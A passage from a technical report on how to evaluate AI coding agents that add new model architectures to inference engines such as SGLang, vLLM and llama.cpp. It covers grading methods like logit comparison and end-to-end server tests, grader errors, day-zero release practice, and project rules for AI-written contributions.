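| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44.0% | 44.7% | 49.1% | 52.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.8% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 55.3% | 64.2% |

Opus leads Sol by almost 20 points at low effort, but they tie at maximum. Luna at maximum effort scores higher than Sol at high effort, and still costs less than a dollar per task. A ranking of models can therefore depend on the effort settings. Choosing the same setting for each model doesn't solve the problem, because "medium" may not mean the same amount of thinking for two companies' models.

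More effort always cost more but didn't always improve the score. Raising Opus from high to maximum effort increased the cost per task from $9.89 to $17.40 and the score by only two points.

An average success rate also doesn't show how reliable a model is, so Williams and colleagues report two more measures from their three runs. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once, and pass^3 is the share it solved all three times. For Sol at maximum effort, these are the 83% and 68% mentioned earlier, so it solved 36 of the 53 tasks every time, 8 once or twice, and 9 never.

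Most tasks were either reliably within Sol's ability or beyond it, so more attempts would not have solved most of the tasks it failed. If every task had instead been equally hard for Sol, with a 75.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once and only 43% all three times.

Pass@3 and pass^3 can favour different models. DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort and Luna at extra-high effort both averaged 55.3%. DeepSeek solved more tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3, 73.6% against 64.2%), but Luna solved more tasks in all three (pass^3, 45.3% against 41.5%). For a port, pass@3 is more useful if somebody can check each attempt and keep one that works, while pass^3 matters more if nobody will check.

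### What a report of such a test has to state

A score is hard to interpret without the name and version of the scaffold, any prepared knowledge it contains, and the effort setting. The report should also include the number of runs per task and the result of each run. A comparison of scaffolds needs at least one rerun with nothing changed.

The report should also state the time and step limits, which mattered much more in the phone study than on SGLang, and whether time spent preparing an index counts towards them.

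Hardware can change the score even when the agent and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Access to the target device also matters for a port, because an agent that can run its code on the phone or GPU can find mistakes that an agent without that access would have to guess at.

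Feedback from the grader also makes the task easier. In the phone study, an agent could tell from an automatic restart that its work was not finished, even without an explanation. Those scores are therefore closer to a measure of success after several tries than on a single attempt.

Finally, the report should include every human intervention, even a brief hint. A person who points out that the agent forgot the phone's runtime supplies the same kind of knowledge as EngineAgent's index, and that remark could turn a failed port into a successful one.

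## How can a grader tell whether the new support is correct?

The most reliable method is to compare the port's logits with those of the reference implementation, then send requests to a running server that has loaded the real checkpoint. Each check catches faults that the other misses. Checks that take less effort pass many broken ports. The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, with one fault that each can miss.

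| Check | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|
| The code compiles and the engine starts | keys and values loaded in each other's places |
| The model writes fluent text | a position error that matters only in long texts |
| Unit tests pass | parts that work separately but not together |
| Logits match the reference | the wrong chat template |
| The live server answers correctly | very slow operation |
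| The server is also fast enough | code that is hard to maintain |

### Compiling, fluent text and unit tests

Code that compiles can still compute the wrong numbers. According to vLLM's *Unit Testing*, the only required test of a new model automatically fills it with dummy weights and checks that it initializes, which is the nearest equivalent to compiling in a Python engine. Tests that compare the model's output with that of Transformers are optional.

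A port that swapped the key and value matrices could pass the required test, because the test uses dummy weights, which have no correct output to compare against. vLLM's maintainers also review the code, but a grader that used only this test would accept almost any port that starts.

Reading some of the model's output is a better check. Swapped keys and values produce obvious nonsense, but a model can write good sentences despite a smaller error. *The PR you would have opened yourself* warns that mistakes in the rotary position embeddings can leave short answers plausible while long ones get steadily worse. A reader can also suspect a fault in correct code, since some pretrained models repeat themselves in long texts anyway.

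Unit tests check one part of the code at a time. Hugging Face's *Writing model tests* describes how Transformers generates more than 100 tests for each new model from a small amount of code. These tests cover saving, loading, text generation and training. Because they are much the same for every model, they can't check details specific to one model. For example, a model that normalizes its queries at the wrong point would still save, load and generate text.

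A contributor can add tests for such details but needs a trustworthy source for the right answers. If a coding agent writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, as Qwen 3.7 Max did with its chat feature.

### Comparing logits

A logit check can find errors that do not show up in the generated text. Modular's *Logit comparison* notes that two models can choose the same token even when their logits differ.

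The example script in Modular's guide compares five generated tokens for each of three prompts. After each step, it adds the port's token to the input of both models. Otherwise, once the models generated different tokens, their inputs would differ and their later logits would no longer be comparable.

Three common measures use the reference logit *z*<sub>i</sub> and the port's logit *z′*<sub>i</sub> for each token *i* in the vocabulary:

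- The largest logit difference is max<sub>i</sub> |*z′*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i</sub>|.
- Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models give their highest logit to the same token.
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities that the logits imply. It equals Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>), where *p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup> is the reference's probability for token *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the port's, calculated in the same way. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

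Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The reference gives them logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the port gives them 1.9, 1.1 and 0.0.

| Token | Reference logit | Port's logit | Reference probability *p* | Port's probability *q* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.665 | 0.625 | 0.04105 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.245 | 0.281 | −0.03384 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.094 | −0.00345 |

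Both models choose token A, and the largest logit difference is 0.1. The last column adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.0038 nats.

The port is close enough by one of the measures Modular suggests but not by another. Its largest KL divergence at any position is within the suggested limit of 0.01. Its cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of logits, is about 0.0019, above the suggested limit of 0.001.

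The measures can disagree much more than this. In the next table, the reference logits are still 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and every port chooses token A.

| Port's logits | Largest logit difference | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 1.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |
| 7.0, 6.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4.0, 2.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.16 |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the port in the second row would produce exactly the right output. The port in the third row has doubled every logit, which might happen if it left out a final scaling step. Its cosine distance is zero, but it gives token A a probability of 87% instead of 67%, so answers sampled from its probabilities would be noticeably less varied. KL divergence is the best guide to how the output will change, while the other measures can help find the cause.

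Modular recommends checking both the average and the highest KL divergence over all positions. If only the highest is large, the port is wrong at one position. If both are large, the port has a systematic error. In the guide's sample results, the average for each prompt is between 0.0007 and 0.0012, and the highest single value is 0.0022. The 0.0038 in the worked example is within the suggested limit but higher than every value in that sample.

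vLLM's optional tests use a looser standard. The strict version requires vLLM and Transformers to produce identical text. The other requires the tokens that each library chooses to be among the other's most likely few. That allows for near ties, but it would also pass all three ports in the table.

### Why logits don't have to be identical

Rounding makes the logits depend slightly on the order of operations, so even two correct implementations seldom match exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0 but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. A port with different kernels adds thousands of numbers in a different order, so small differences are normal.

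In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user of both libraries reported differences of about 0.001 to 0.002 in log-probability (the logarithm of a token's probability) on the same GPU. In the worked example, the log-probability of token A differs by 0.062, roughly 30 times the larger of those figures. One user's figures don't establish a standard, but they suggest that a gap that large deserves an explanation even if it is within the limit.

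Small differences matter most when two tokens are almost tied. If the reference gives the top two tokens logits of 1.00 and 0.99 and the port gives them 0.99 and 1.00, their top tokens differ. If the only other token has a logit of 0 in both, the KL divergence is only about 0.00004 nats.

Such near ties make an exact match unlikely over a long answer. Suppose rounding has an independent 0.1% chance of changing the chosen token at each position. The chance that a 1,000-token answer stays identical is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. A grader that required identical text would therefore reject a correct port 63% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, it would reject nearly every correct port. Most of the answer after the first different token may also change, because each token depends on the ones before it.

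Even a single engine may not produce the same text twice from the same prompt. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token and generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

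Thinking Machines found that the main cause was the number of requests the server was processing together. The kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can change the rounding in one user's answer. With kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, even with an improved attention kernel. They make one engine's answers repeatable, but a port could still differ slightly from a reference that uses other kernels.

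A tester can distinguish rounding errors from a real mistake by raising the precision of the arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a method that stores weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors much smaller. If the outputs of the port and the reference get much closer when both run this way, the difference was probably due to rounding. If the gap stays the same, the port probably performs a different computation.

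Another option is to measure the normal difference in logits first. llama.cpp's instructions for converting models recommend checking that the previous model in the same family passes the logit comparison before working on a new one, because existing models can have small numerical differences that cause mismatches without affecting the quality of the text. A contributor who skips this step might spend days searching the new port for the cause of a mismatch that existed before the port or isn't a bug. llama.cpp also has a tool that records a 16-bit model's logits for later comparison, mainly to measure how much quality a compressed version loses.

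### What a logit check can miss

Most quick logit checks use short inputs. In llama.cpp's *scripts* (2025), a pull request for a tool that compares log-probabilities across frameworks, the maintainer Georgi Gerganov noted that the tool tested the model with a mostly empty context. If a model's attention should cover only the latest 4,096 tokens but the port lets it cover everything, the port is right for the first 4,096 tokens and wrong after that. A check with one-sentence prompts would never find the error.

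NVIDIA's *Add New Models* recommends comparing vLLM's log-probabilities with those of Hugging Face's code and testing sequences of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. It also recommends repeating the tests, for example ten times, and trying different ways of splitting the model across GPUs. A port of a model that accepts images also needs to be tested with image inputs.

A logit check also bypasses whatever the engine does before and after running the network. If the grader supplies the tokens itself, it won't detect a chat template that marks the user's turn incorrectly or a server that ignores a setting in the request. Nor will it detect a bug in the Transformers reference code if the port reproduces it, because the logits will still match.

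### What tests on a live server add

An end-to-end test catches many of these faults by using the engine as a customer would. Williams and colleagues count a test as end-to-end only if it meets six conditions. It has to load a real pretrained checkpoint, run SGLang's actual code with no simulated parts, and exercise the feature being tested through that code. It also has to start a separate server process, send requests through a public interface, and check something a caller could see. Their benchmark has 276 such tests, spread over 19 of its 53 tasks. They took or adapted 242 of the tests from SGLang's own repository and wrote the other 34.

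To measure what the end-to-end tests add, Williams and colleagues scored the same patches with and without them. The pass rate across 627 attempts at the 19 tasks was 69.4% without them and 45.9% with them. The difference is 147 attempts that passed every other test but failed on the live server, about one in three of those that would otherwise have counted as successes.

The effect is even larger for the three tasks that add a new model:

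| Port | End-to-end tests | Other tests | Attempts that passed everything | Attempts that failed only end-to-end tests | Attempts that also failed other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| SDAR | 2 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 8 |

For Gemma 4, 32 of the 33 attempts passed the other tests, but half of those failed on the live server. The server tests send text and images. They also send several prompts together and check that the answers come back in the right order with their log-probabilities. Across the three ports, the success rate was 35%, but it would have been 85% without the end-to-end tests.

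Removing tests can never lower a pass rate, so the gap could only have been zero or positive. Four of the 19 tasks have only end-to-end tests, so when those are removed, every attempt with a valid result passes. Leaving out these four tasks hardly changes the gap, since the pass rate on the other 15 still rises from 38.6% to 61.4% when the end-to-end tests are removed. Williams and colleagues also estimated how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, and found a 95% interval of 13 to 34 percentage points for the gap on all 19.

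Williams and colleagues ran a control to check whether the live server mattered or whether removing any tests would have had the same effect. On the 12 tasks where they could match the two kinds of test, they removed 38 end-to-end tests and counted how many failed attempts became passes. Then they put those tests back, removed 38 other tests from the same tasks, and counted again. They repeated the comparison 10,000 times with different random selections.

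Removing end-to-end tests changed an average of 16.1 of the 396 attempts from a fail to a pass, compared with 8.0 for other tests. End-to-end tests were therefore about twice as likely to be the only tests an attempt failed. But the difference is only 2.1 percentage points, and its 95% interval, from −0.5 to 4.3, includes zero. The interval reflects only which tests were removed, so it would be wider if it also allowed for a different choice of tasks.

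The control also changes the test suite much less than removing every end-to-end test does. Gemma 4 has three end-to-end tests and only two others, so at least one end-to-end test always remained and could still reject a broken port. The control therefore can't show how much of the full 23-point gap is specific to live servers.

The results for individual tasks suggest that much of the gap arises because some tasks have few other tests. In the nine tasks with one to eight other tests, 108 of 297 attempts failed only on the live server, compared with 5 of 198 in the six tasks with 13 or more. More thorough unit and integration tests might have caught many of the same faults earlier. But the two groups contain different kinds of work, and many attempts in the second group failed the other tests anyway.

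It is still worth testing a new port through the server, because a grader may not know which internal parts an agent will change, which makes it hard to write a unit test for each one in advance. A request to the server passes through every part needed to handle it, however the agent has arranged those parts.

One correct answer from an idle server is not enough, though, because servers keep information between requests and handle many at once. On the benchmark's GPU tasks, pass rates were 21 percentage points lower when the tests checked information kept from one operation to the next, and 29 points lower when they checked overlapping operations. Only six tasks check overlapping operations, so the second figure is less certain. None of the three new-model tasks explicitly tests either property, so a port that passed could still fail when many people use it.

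### Checking speed

A correct port can still be too slow to use, for example when linear attention runs without a dedicated kernel. *The PR you would have opened yourself* describes a less obvious fault, in which 32-bit numbers get into calculations that should use 16 bits. This slows the model down without producing an error message, and a logit check is unlikely to reveal it because the extra precision doesn't make the answers worse.

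Speed is harder to grade than a logit difference because the same code runs at different speeds on different machines. Williams and colleagues set minimum performance requirements for three tasks. They confirmed on several H100 machines that the original code reliably failed these requirements and the human solution reliably met them.

All three of those tasks involve speeding up existing operations. None of the twelve enablement tasks has a speed requirement, so the success rates for SGLang ports include any slow but correct ports that finished the tests in time. For a new architecture, a tester could base a speed requirement on a supported model of similar size and design, with a generous margin for new operations.

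### Errors in the grader

A grader is also a program, and it may accept a broken port or reject a good one. Williams and colleagues used two controls to find such errors. In the no-op control, they graded the unchanged repository, which had to fail every test of the new behaviour and pass every test of existing behaviour. If the unchanged code passes a test for Gemma 4 support, that test evidently doesn't detect whether the support is there. In the known-solution control, they graded the human developers' change, which had to pass every test. If it fails one, the test or its environment is faulty. All 53 final tasks passed both controls.

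However, the controls cover only two pieces of code, and an agent may write something different. The tests may reject a valid alternative because they check for a name that isn't in the instructions, such as `edit_only` in the Django task on SWE-bench. They may also accept a shortcut. For example, a port that handles only text will pass if no test sends an image.

To find these cases, Williams and colleagues had agents attempt the tasks, then examined solutions that wrongly passed or wrongly failed. They also compared each instruction with its tests to find requirements that the tests didn't check. Human reviewers decided what to change.

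Williams and colleagues reviewed 54 candidate tasks and changed the graders for 27 of them. For 22, they changed the tests that determine the score. For the other five, they changed how the grader ran or which source files it relied on, which matters because an agent can edit files that the grader later uses. Twenty-three of the final 53 tasks include corrections from this review. Some of the faults may have been minor, and Williams and colleagues don't report how many would have changed a score. But half of the graders needed changes even though specialists had prepared the tasks with a known solution and plenty of time, so someone who writes a grader on the morning of a release should expect to make mistakes too.

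Tasks that no agent has solved need extra scrutiny, because the task may be very hard or the grader may be broken. Nine of the final tasks had no successful attempts when Williams and colleagues first assessed them. The reviewers read each task's instructions, tests and failed attempts before treating it as hard. Agents later solved four of the nine.

### When there is no known solution

On release day, a tester can still run the no-op control but has no finished port to use as the known solution. Huang and colleagues faced this problem in their forward tasks and relied on the PyTorch reference instead. Their grader itself also rebuilt the program and ran it on the phone, so the agent couldn't pass just by reporting success.

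A port can be graded by comparing its output with that of a reference implementation. But the phone may use different number formats from the desktop computer, and the reference doesn't show how much rounding error to allow. And if every agent fails, the tester has no working port to check whether the grader is wrong.

The tester can fill part of this gap with a model that the engine already supports. That model should pass the same grader on the same phone, and the tester can use its logit differences to set the tolerance. The tester can then break the model in ways such as swapping its keys and values or changing the size of its attention window. If the grader still accepts the broken version, the tests are too weak. These checks don't cover what is new in the new model, but the tester can run them before release day.

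The tester also has to make sure that the port implements the model itself. If the rules allow the engine to call the Transformers code, an agent could match the reference output perfectly by running the reference implementation. Modular prevented this in its Wan 2.1 exercise by banning existing libraries.

### A serving fault that looked like a working model

A comparison of hosting companies in August 2025 showed how a serving fault can go unnoticed in ordinary use. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discussed tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released ten days earlier. The testing company Artificial Analysis had run the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each provider's service. All the providers were supposed to be running the same model at high reasoning effort.

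Six of the providers had a median score of 93.3%. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, Amazon 83.3% and Groq 86.7%. CompactifAI scored 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed models, so a bug probably didn't cause its low score.

Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft employee, confirmed that the cause at Azure was an older version of vLLM, which ignored the setting for reasoning effort and ran every request at medium effort. Microsoft had fixed the fault by the time Willison wrote about it. Five days later, Azure and Groq were both at 93.3%, while Amazon was at 80.0% and Google, a new entry, at 83.3%.

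Azure's version would have passed most of the checks described above, since it started, wrote fluent text and solved most of the problems. A logit comparison would probably have missed the fault, because the network could be computing correctly and only the instruction about effort was missing. Even an end-to-end test would have missed it unless the test checked that changing the effort setting had an effect.

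A small benchmark run might not have been convincing either. AIME has 30 questions a year, so 93.3% is 28 correct answers and 80% is 24. A difference of four questions in one attempt could easily be due to chance, which is why the 32 repetitions mattered.

Willison called for a standard set of tests that providers and their customers could run. He pointed out that tool calling is especially easy to get wrong, because a model learns one exact format for its requests to other software. OpenAI published a compatibility test for gpt-oss that covers tool calling. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a regular index of provider accuracy, starting with gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It runs the official weights on its own servers and reports how much of the resulting accuracy each provider preserves. It notes that some providers lose accuracy because they compress the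 weights or tune for speed, and that "sometimes they simply ship bugs".

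## What does support written on a real release day show?

Support written on a real release day shows very little on its own about any model's ability to write code. Engineers from several companies usually prepare the support for a big release together, and much of that work happens in private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the code a coding agent wrote. Smaller contributions made in public are easier to judge. In the best-documented case, an experienced contributor used Codex to add the video model VidEoMT to Transformers.

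### How companies prepare for a big release

Day-zero support "is rarely one pull request written after a release announcement", according to vLLM (2026). At the time, vLLM's developers were preparing to support Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on July 27. It had already shared details of the architecture with the vLLM team, and a few partners approved by both sides were testing the unreleased code. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, used early versions of vLLM and SGLang to prepare its own K3 service and contributed changes back to vLLM.

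vLLM's acknowledgements divide the work among four companies. One of them, Inferact, employs several of vLLM's developers.

| Company | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | the first version of the model code, and work on prefix caching |
| Inferact | integration into vLLM, changes to the cache manager, image input, chat format and tool calls |
| Nvidia | kernels for linear attention and for K3's new connections between layers |
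| AMD | the first version for AMD's GPUs |

The hardest part was prefix caching, which lets an engine reuse earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. With ordinary attention, the engine keeps the cache entries for the shared text. But most of K3's layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary that changes with every token. To reuse the summary, the engine needs a copy from the point where the shared text ends, and the copies are too big to save at every token. Before this change, vLLM could reuse copies only at the ends of blocks several thousand tokens long. With blocks of 4,096 tokens, for example, if two requests shared only their first 4,000 tokens, the second could not reuse any work from the first. The developers changed the cache manager so that it can also save a copy partway through a block.

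This change affects the core of the engine and helps other models with linear attention, so it is more than a port of K3. vLLM's notes for version 0.27.0 list another eight pull requests for K3, including separate ones for the model files, for some of the kernels, and for the Python and Rust code that handles users' requests.

The support still had gaps on release day. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), users could at first run K3 only from ready-made Docker images, because the code depended on unreleased versions of other software. Some of the code also came from outside the four companies. After Moonshot published a kernel for K3's linear attention, an independent contributor, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on Nvidia's H100. vLLM's developers tested the improvements on newer GPUs and adopted them within a day.

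Developers often take part in other releases too. vLLM's *All Posts* lists twelve posts about day-zero support since mid-October 2026, and eight of them name the model's developer among the authors, including Amazon, Baidu, Mistral and Nvidia. This suggests that the developer was involved before the release, though it doesn't show that the developer wrote the code.

Transformers has a similar process. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* tells developers who want day-zero support to send an email a few weeks before release. They and Hugging Face then work in a private copy of the library until the checkpoint is ready, and Hugging Face sometimes writes the implementation itself.

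Coding agents have helped with some of this work. vLLM credits "agent-driven optimization" with cutting decode latency by a factor of 2.71 for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection. In October, Benjamin Chislett of Nvidia described using agents to help speed up K3. Both examples concern speed, and an agent that speeds up a working port can compare its changes with a correct version. They don't show that the agent could have written the port.

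### How Codex added VidEoMT

VidEoMT, from researchers in Eindhoven, divides the frames of a video into labelled regions. When Niels decided to add it to Transformers in early 2026, the researchers had just released it, and there was no finished port that Codex could have learned in training or downloaded.

Niels did some of the work before he wrote a prompt. He copied the researchers' code to his computer, downloaded one checkpoint, and ran a Transformers command that creates about 15 files for a new model from an existing one. VidEoMT is based on EoMT, an earlier model that Transformers already supported, so he chose EoMT as the template.

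He then asked Codex, running GPT-5.3 Codex, to write the model code and a script to convert that one checkpoint, then check that the port gave exactly the same outputs as the original for the same dummy inputs. In his experience, an agent can get lost if it tries to convert every checkpoint at once, and once one works, the others usually need only small changes. He told Codex to leave the tests for later and to keep notes in a file so that it could resume in a later session.

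Codex returned a first draft after about 10 minutes. Niels then asked it to continue about ten times, mostly with general instructions such as working from the bottom up. When he was happy with the result, he opened a pull request and told the Hugging Face team that AI had written all the code. The maintainers reviewed it in about four rounds, and each time Niels asked Codex to address their comments. After they merged it, Codex converted the remaining seven checkpoints in around 20 minutes.

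His first port had been much slower. In 2020 he added the TAPAS model by hand, which took several weeks to months of his free time. He had to translate it from TensorFlow to PyTorch, compare the two versions layer by layer, and find a package for an operation that PyTorch lacked. But comparing the two ports doesn't measure how much time an agent saves, because in 2020 he was also learning PyTorch and Git. By 2026 he was far more experienced, and he had picked a model that closely resembled one already in the library.

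Niels had tried to automate this work before December 2025, but the agents had failed. He attributes the difference to better models. That is plausible, but he gives no details of the failures, so better instructions may have helped too. He had also found it harder to supply the necessary files to the cloud version of Codex than to the version on his own computer.

The VidEoMT port shows that GPT-5.3 Codex could write code that maintainers would accept when an expert chose the template, limited the task and judged when the work was ready. It is weaker evidence of whether Codex could have found everything that needed changing, because the Transformers command had already created most of the necessary files. Many agents failed at that step on the phone engines. One success also doesn't give a success rate, and people seldom write about ports that failed, though Niels reports using the same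 approach for three other models.

### A port that llama.cpp did not accept

A working port may never become official support. In *llama.cpp Support Now Available!*, Hugging Face user nologik announced a port of the IQuest-Coder Loop models to llama.cpp. These models run through their layers twice and use learned gates to combine two kinds of attention, one of which uses keys and values saved from the first pass. nologik reported that a 40-billion-parameter version worked but generated only about 0.8 tokens per second.

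One commenter replied that llama.cpp had rejected the pull request as AI-generated code that broke its guidelines. Another agreed that the project had rejected it but defended the code and hinted that Claude had written it. The announcement doesn't mention AI. The case is therefore poor evidence of what any model can do, but it does show that a model missing from llama.cpp may still have a working port elsewhere.

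### What maintainers want besides passing tests

Maintainers have to look after a port long after its author has moved on. llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md* warns that most of the work on a feature comes after the merge. If the author won't commit to that work, the maintainer who merges the code has to take responsibility for it. Some of this work makes the port faster. vLLM reports that its throughput for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose fivefold on one benchmark within three weeks of release.

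Maintainers also want code that looks like the rest of the project. While revising llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md*, a maintainer complained that people who add new models often copy existing code and scatter useless comments through it. The file now gives an example in which someone copies a line that creates the variable `inp_pos` and adds a comment saying it contains the positions. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, so no test would catch it, but a reviewer still has to read it.

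Coding agents have made code review a bigger problem. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) estimates that Transformers received about 44 AI-written pull requests a month in the third quarter of 2025 and 167 in April 2026. In one case, 39 people responded to the same request by submitting nearly identical changes, each for a different model.

As an experiment, Hugging Face had agents merge hundreds of these pull requests into a copy of the library. Three small models then got the same scores as before on three benchmarks. This is a weak check because every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each benchmark had only about 20 questions. Even if the changes were harmless, they might not be worth maintaining.

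All three projects now have rules for AI-written contributions:

| Project | What the human contributor must do | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | write most of the code, and be able to explain and debug all of it without AI | no AI-written pull request descriptions, commit messages or replies to reviewers |
| vLLM | review every changed line, test the feature end to end, and disclose the use of AI | six open pull requests at a time for people without write access |
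| Transformers | review every changed line, test the feature end to end, and disclose the use of AI | no use of agents by first-time contributors to create pull requests |

The rules on agents change quickly, and not always in the same direction. In spring 2026, llama.cpp's rules still prohibited agents from writing any code for contributors. The June version allows it if the contributor has already designed the solution. Hugging Face became stricter. In June it asked new users not to submit pull requests written purely by agents, though they could still use agents for drafting. By July it was asking first-time contributors not to create pull requests with agents at all.

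Whether a port is accepted can therefore depend on who submits it. Niels was a well-known contributor when he submitted VidEoMT in early 2026. If a newcomer had submitted the same code in July, Hugging Face would probably have closed the pull request without review. llama.cpp's rules would have excluded the code no matter who submitted it, because Codex wrote nearly all of it.

vLLM also wants a design discussion before any major architectural change of more than 500 lines, not counting kernels and tests. Its guidelines say that the team is small and has to put some pull requests ahead of others. Contributors can expect news from a reviewer every two or three days, so an outsider who submits a port on release day is unlikely to see it merged that day.

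vLLM's testing system is also heavily loaded. Luu reports that it used 13 million minutes of machine time in June 2026, when the developers merged 1,918 changes. That is about 113 hours per merged change, although the total also includes nightly runs and unmerged changes. The full suite has 266 jobs, but a pull request triggers only those that seem relevant, and the developers skip many end-to-end tests to save time and money.

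Some faults reach released versions. vLLM 0.20.0, from May 2026, broke OpenAI's gpt-oss on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when users split the model across several of them. It also made DeepSeek V4 much slower on another Nvidia system. Both models had worked before, and vLLM's developers fixed the problems in two emergency releases. They now measure the speed and accuracy of selected models every night, in 17 combinations of model and hardware, and release a new version only if it passes those checks and the full test suite.

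### What present or missing support tells us

If vLLM supports a new model on the day of its release, that is very weak evidence that the model wrote the support itself, because popular models usually get day-zero support anyway. This holds even if the developer advertises the model as an excellent programmer.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. An observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

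P(observation if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation if it is false)

Suppose support arrives on time for 97% of big releases when the model writes it and for 95% when engineers do. Seeing on-time support then multiplies the odds that the model wrote it by 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02. That would raise a 10% probability to 10.2%.

Missing support is weak evidence that no available model could write it. A closed model has no public weights for vLLM to load. Outsiders may not get an open model's checkpoint until release day, and they may not have the hardware to run it. vLLM recommends eight Nvidia B300 GPUs for K3, or at least 16 of the older B200s. A contributor without that hardware could write the code and try it on a tiny version with random weights, but couldn't check the real model's answers.

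When a model lacks support in Transformers, often nobody has tried very hard to add it. Hugging Face says that popular models usually get support within a week even if their developers don't ask for it, while models with little demand wait longer. Developers can also publish their own model code alongside the checkpoint and never submit it to Transformers. Someone who looks only at the library's list of models can't distinguish that choice from a failed port.

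Some invented percentages show why it matters whether anyone made a serious attempt to write the support. Suppose that an obscure model lacks support on release day 80% of the time when some agent could have written it, and 98% of the time when none could. If the chance that an agent could do it was 50% beforehand, the missing support lowers it only to about 45%. Now suppose that someone gives a suitable agent the checkpoint, the hardware and enough time. A capable agent might still fail 30% of the time, and the attempt would fail 98% of the time if no agent could do it. A recorded failure would then lower the chance from 50% to about 23%.

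### Records that would make a release informative

The public record is usually least complete for the releases that were prepared most carefully. When engineers work in a private copy of the code, outsiders may see the finished version but none of the failed attempts. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists each model's name, date and a short description, but not who or what wrote the code. vLLM asks contributors to name AI tools in their commit messages. A label such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" shows that Claude helped, but not whether it wrote one function or the whole port.

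The most useful record would be the agent's complete log, including every message from a human. Hugging Face published logs of this kind for its merging experiment. In one batch, the agent merged or repaired some pull requests, abandoned one because the library had changed too much, and undid another after it failed the checks. A summary that listed only the merged changes would have left out those failures.

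The developer should also publish a port's code as it was before human review. If reviewers find a serious mistake and explain how to fix it, the final version reflects their knowledge as well as the agent's. Fixes from the following weeks matter too, because a port that needs constant repair is worth less than one that keeps working.

It would also help if a company like Moonshot announced, before releasing its next model, which agent would write the support, for which engine, and with how much time and human help. It could then run the attempt in private and publish the log on release day, whether or not the port worked. If the agent was the new model itself, outsiders still wouldn't know whether it had seen the company's internal code in training, but they would know what it had done and how often it had failed.

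## Does success carry over to other programming work?

Success at adding models to an engine carries over only partly to other programming work. It separates strong coding models from weak ones fairly well, but it poorly predicts which leading models will do better at other tasks, even on the same engine. Results on related tests vary a good deal with the type of task, the codebase and the scoring method.

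### Six kinds of work on one engine

The cleanest comparison is within SGLang, because Williams and colleagues gave every model the same scaffold for all 53 tasks. Twelve of these are enablement tasks, and the rest fall into five other families of work.

| Family (number of tasks) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of all 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
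| Model and backend enablement (12) | 72% | 50% | 72% | 47% | 43% |
| Distributed execution and scheduling (4) | 50% | 58% | 25% | 67% | 44% |
| Caching and stored state (7) | 57% | 71% | 43% | 48% | 47% |
| Serving interfaces (8) | 96% | 88% | 79% | 79% | 66% |
| Speculative and other advanced decoding (14) | 76% | 83% | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Kernels, weight compression and speed (8) | 87% | 100% | 71% | 75% | 75% |

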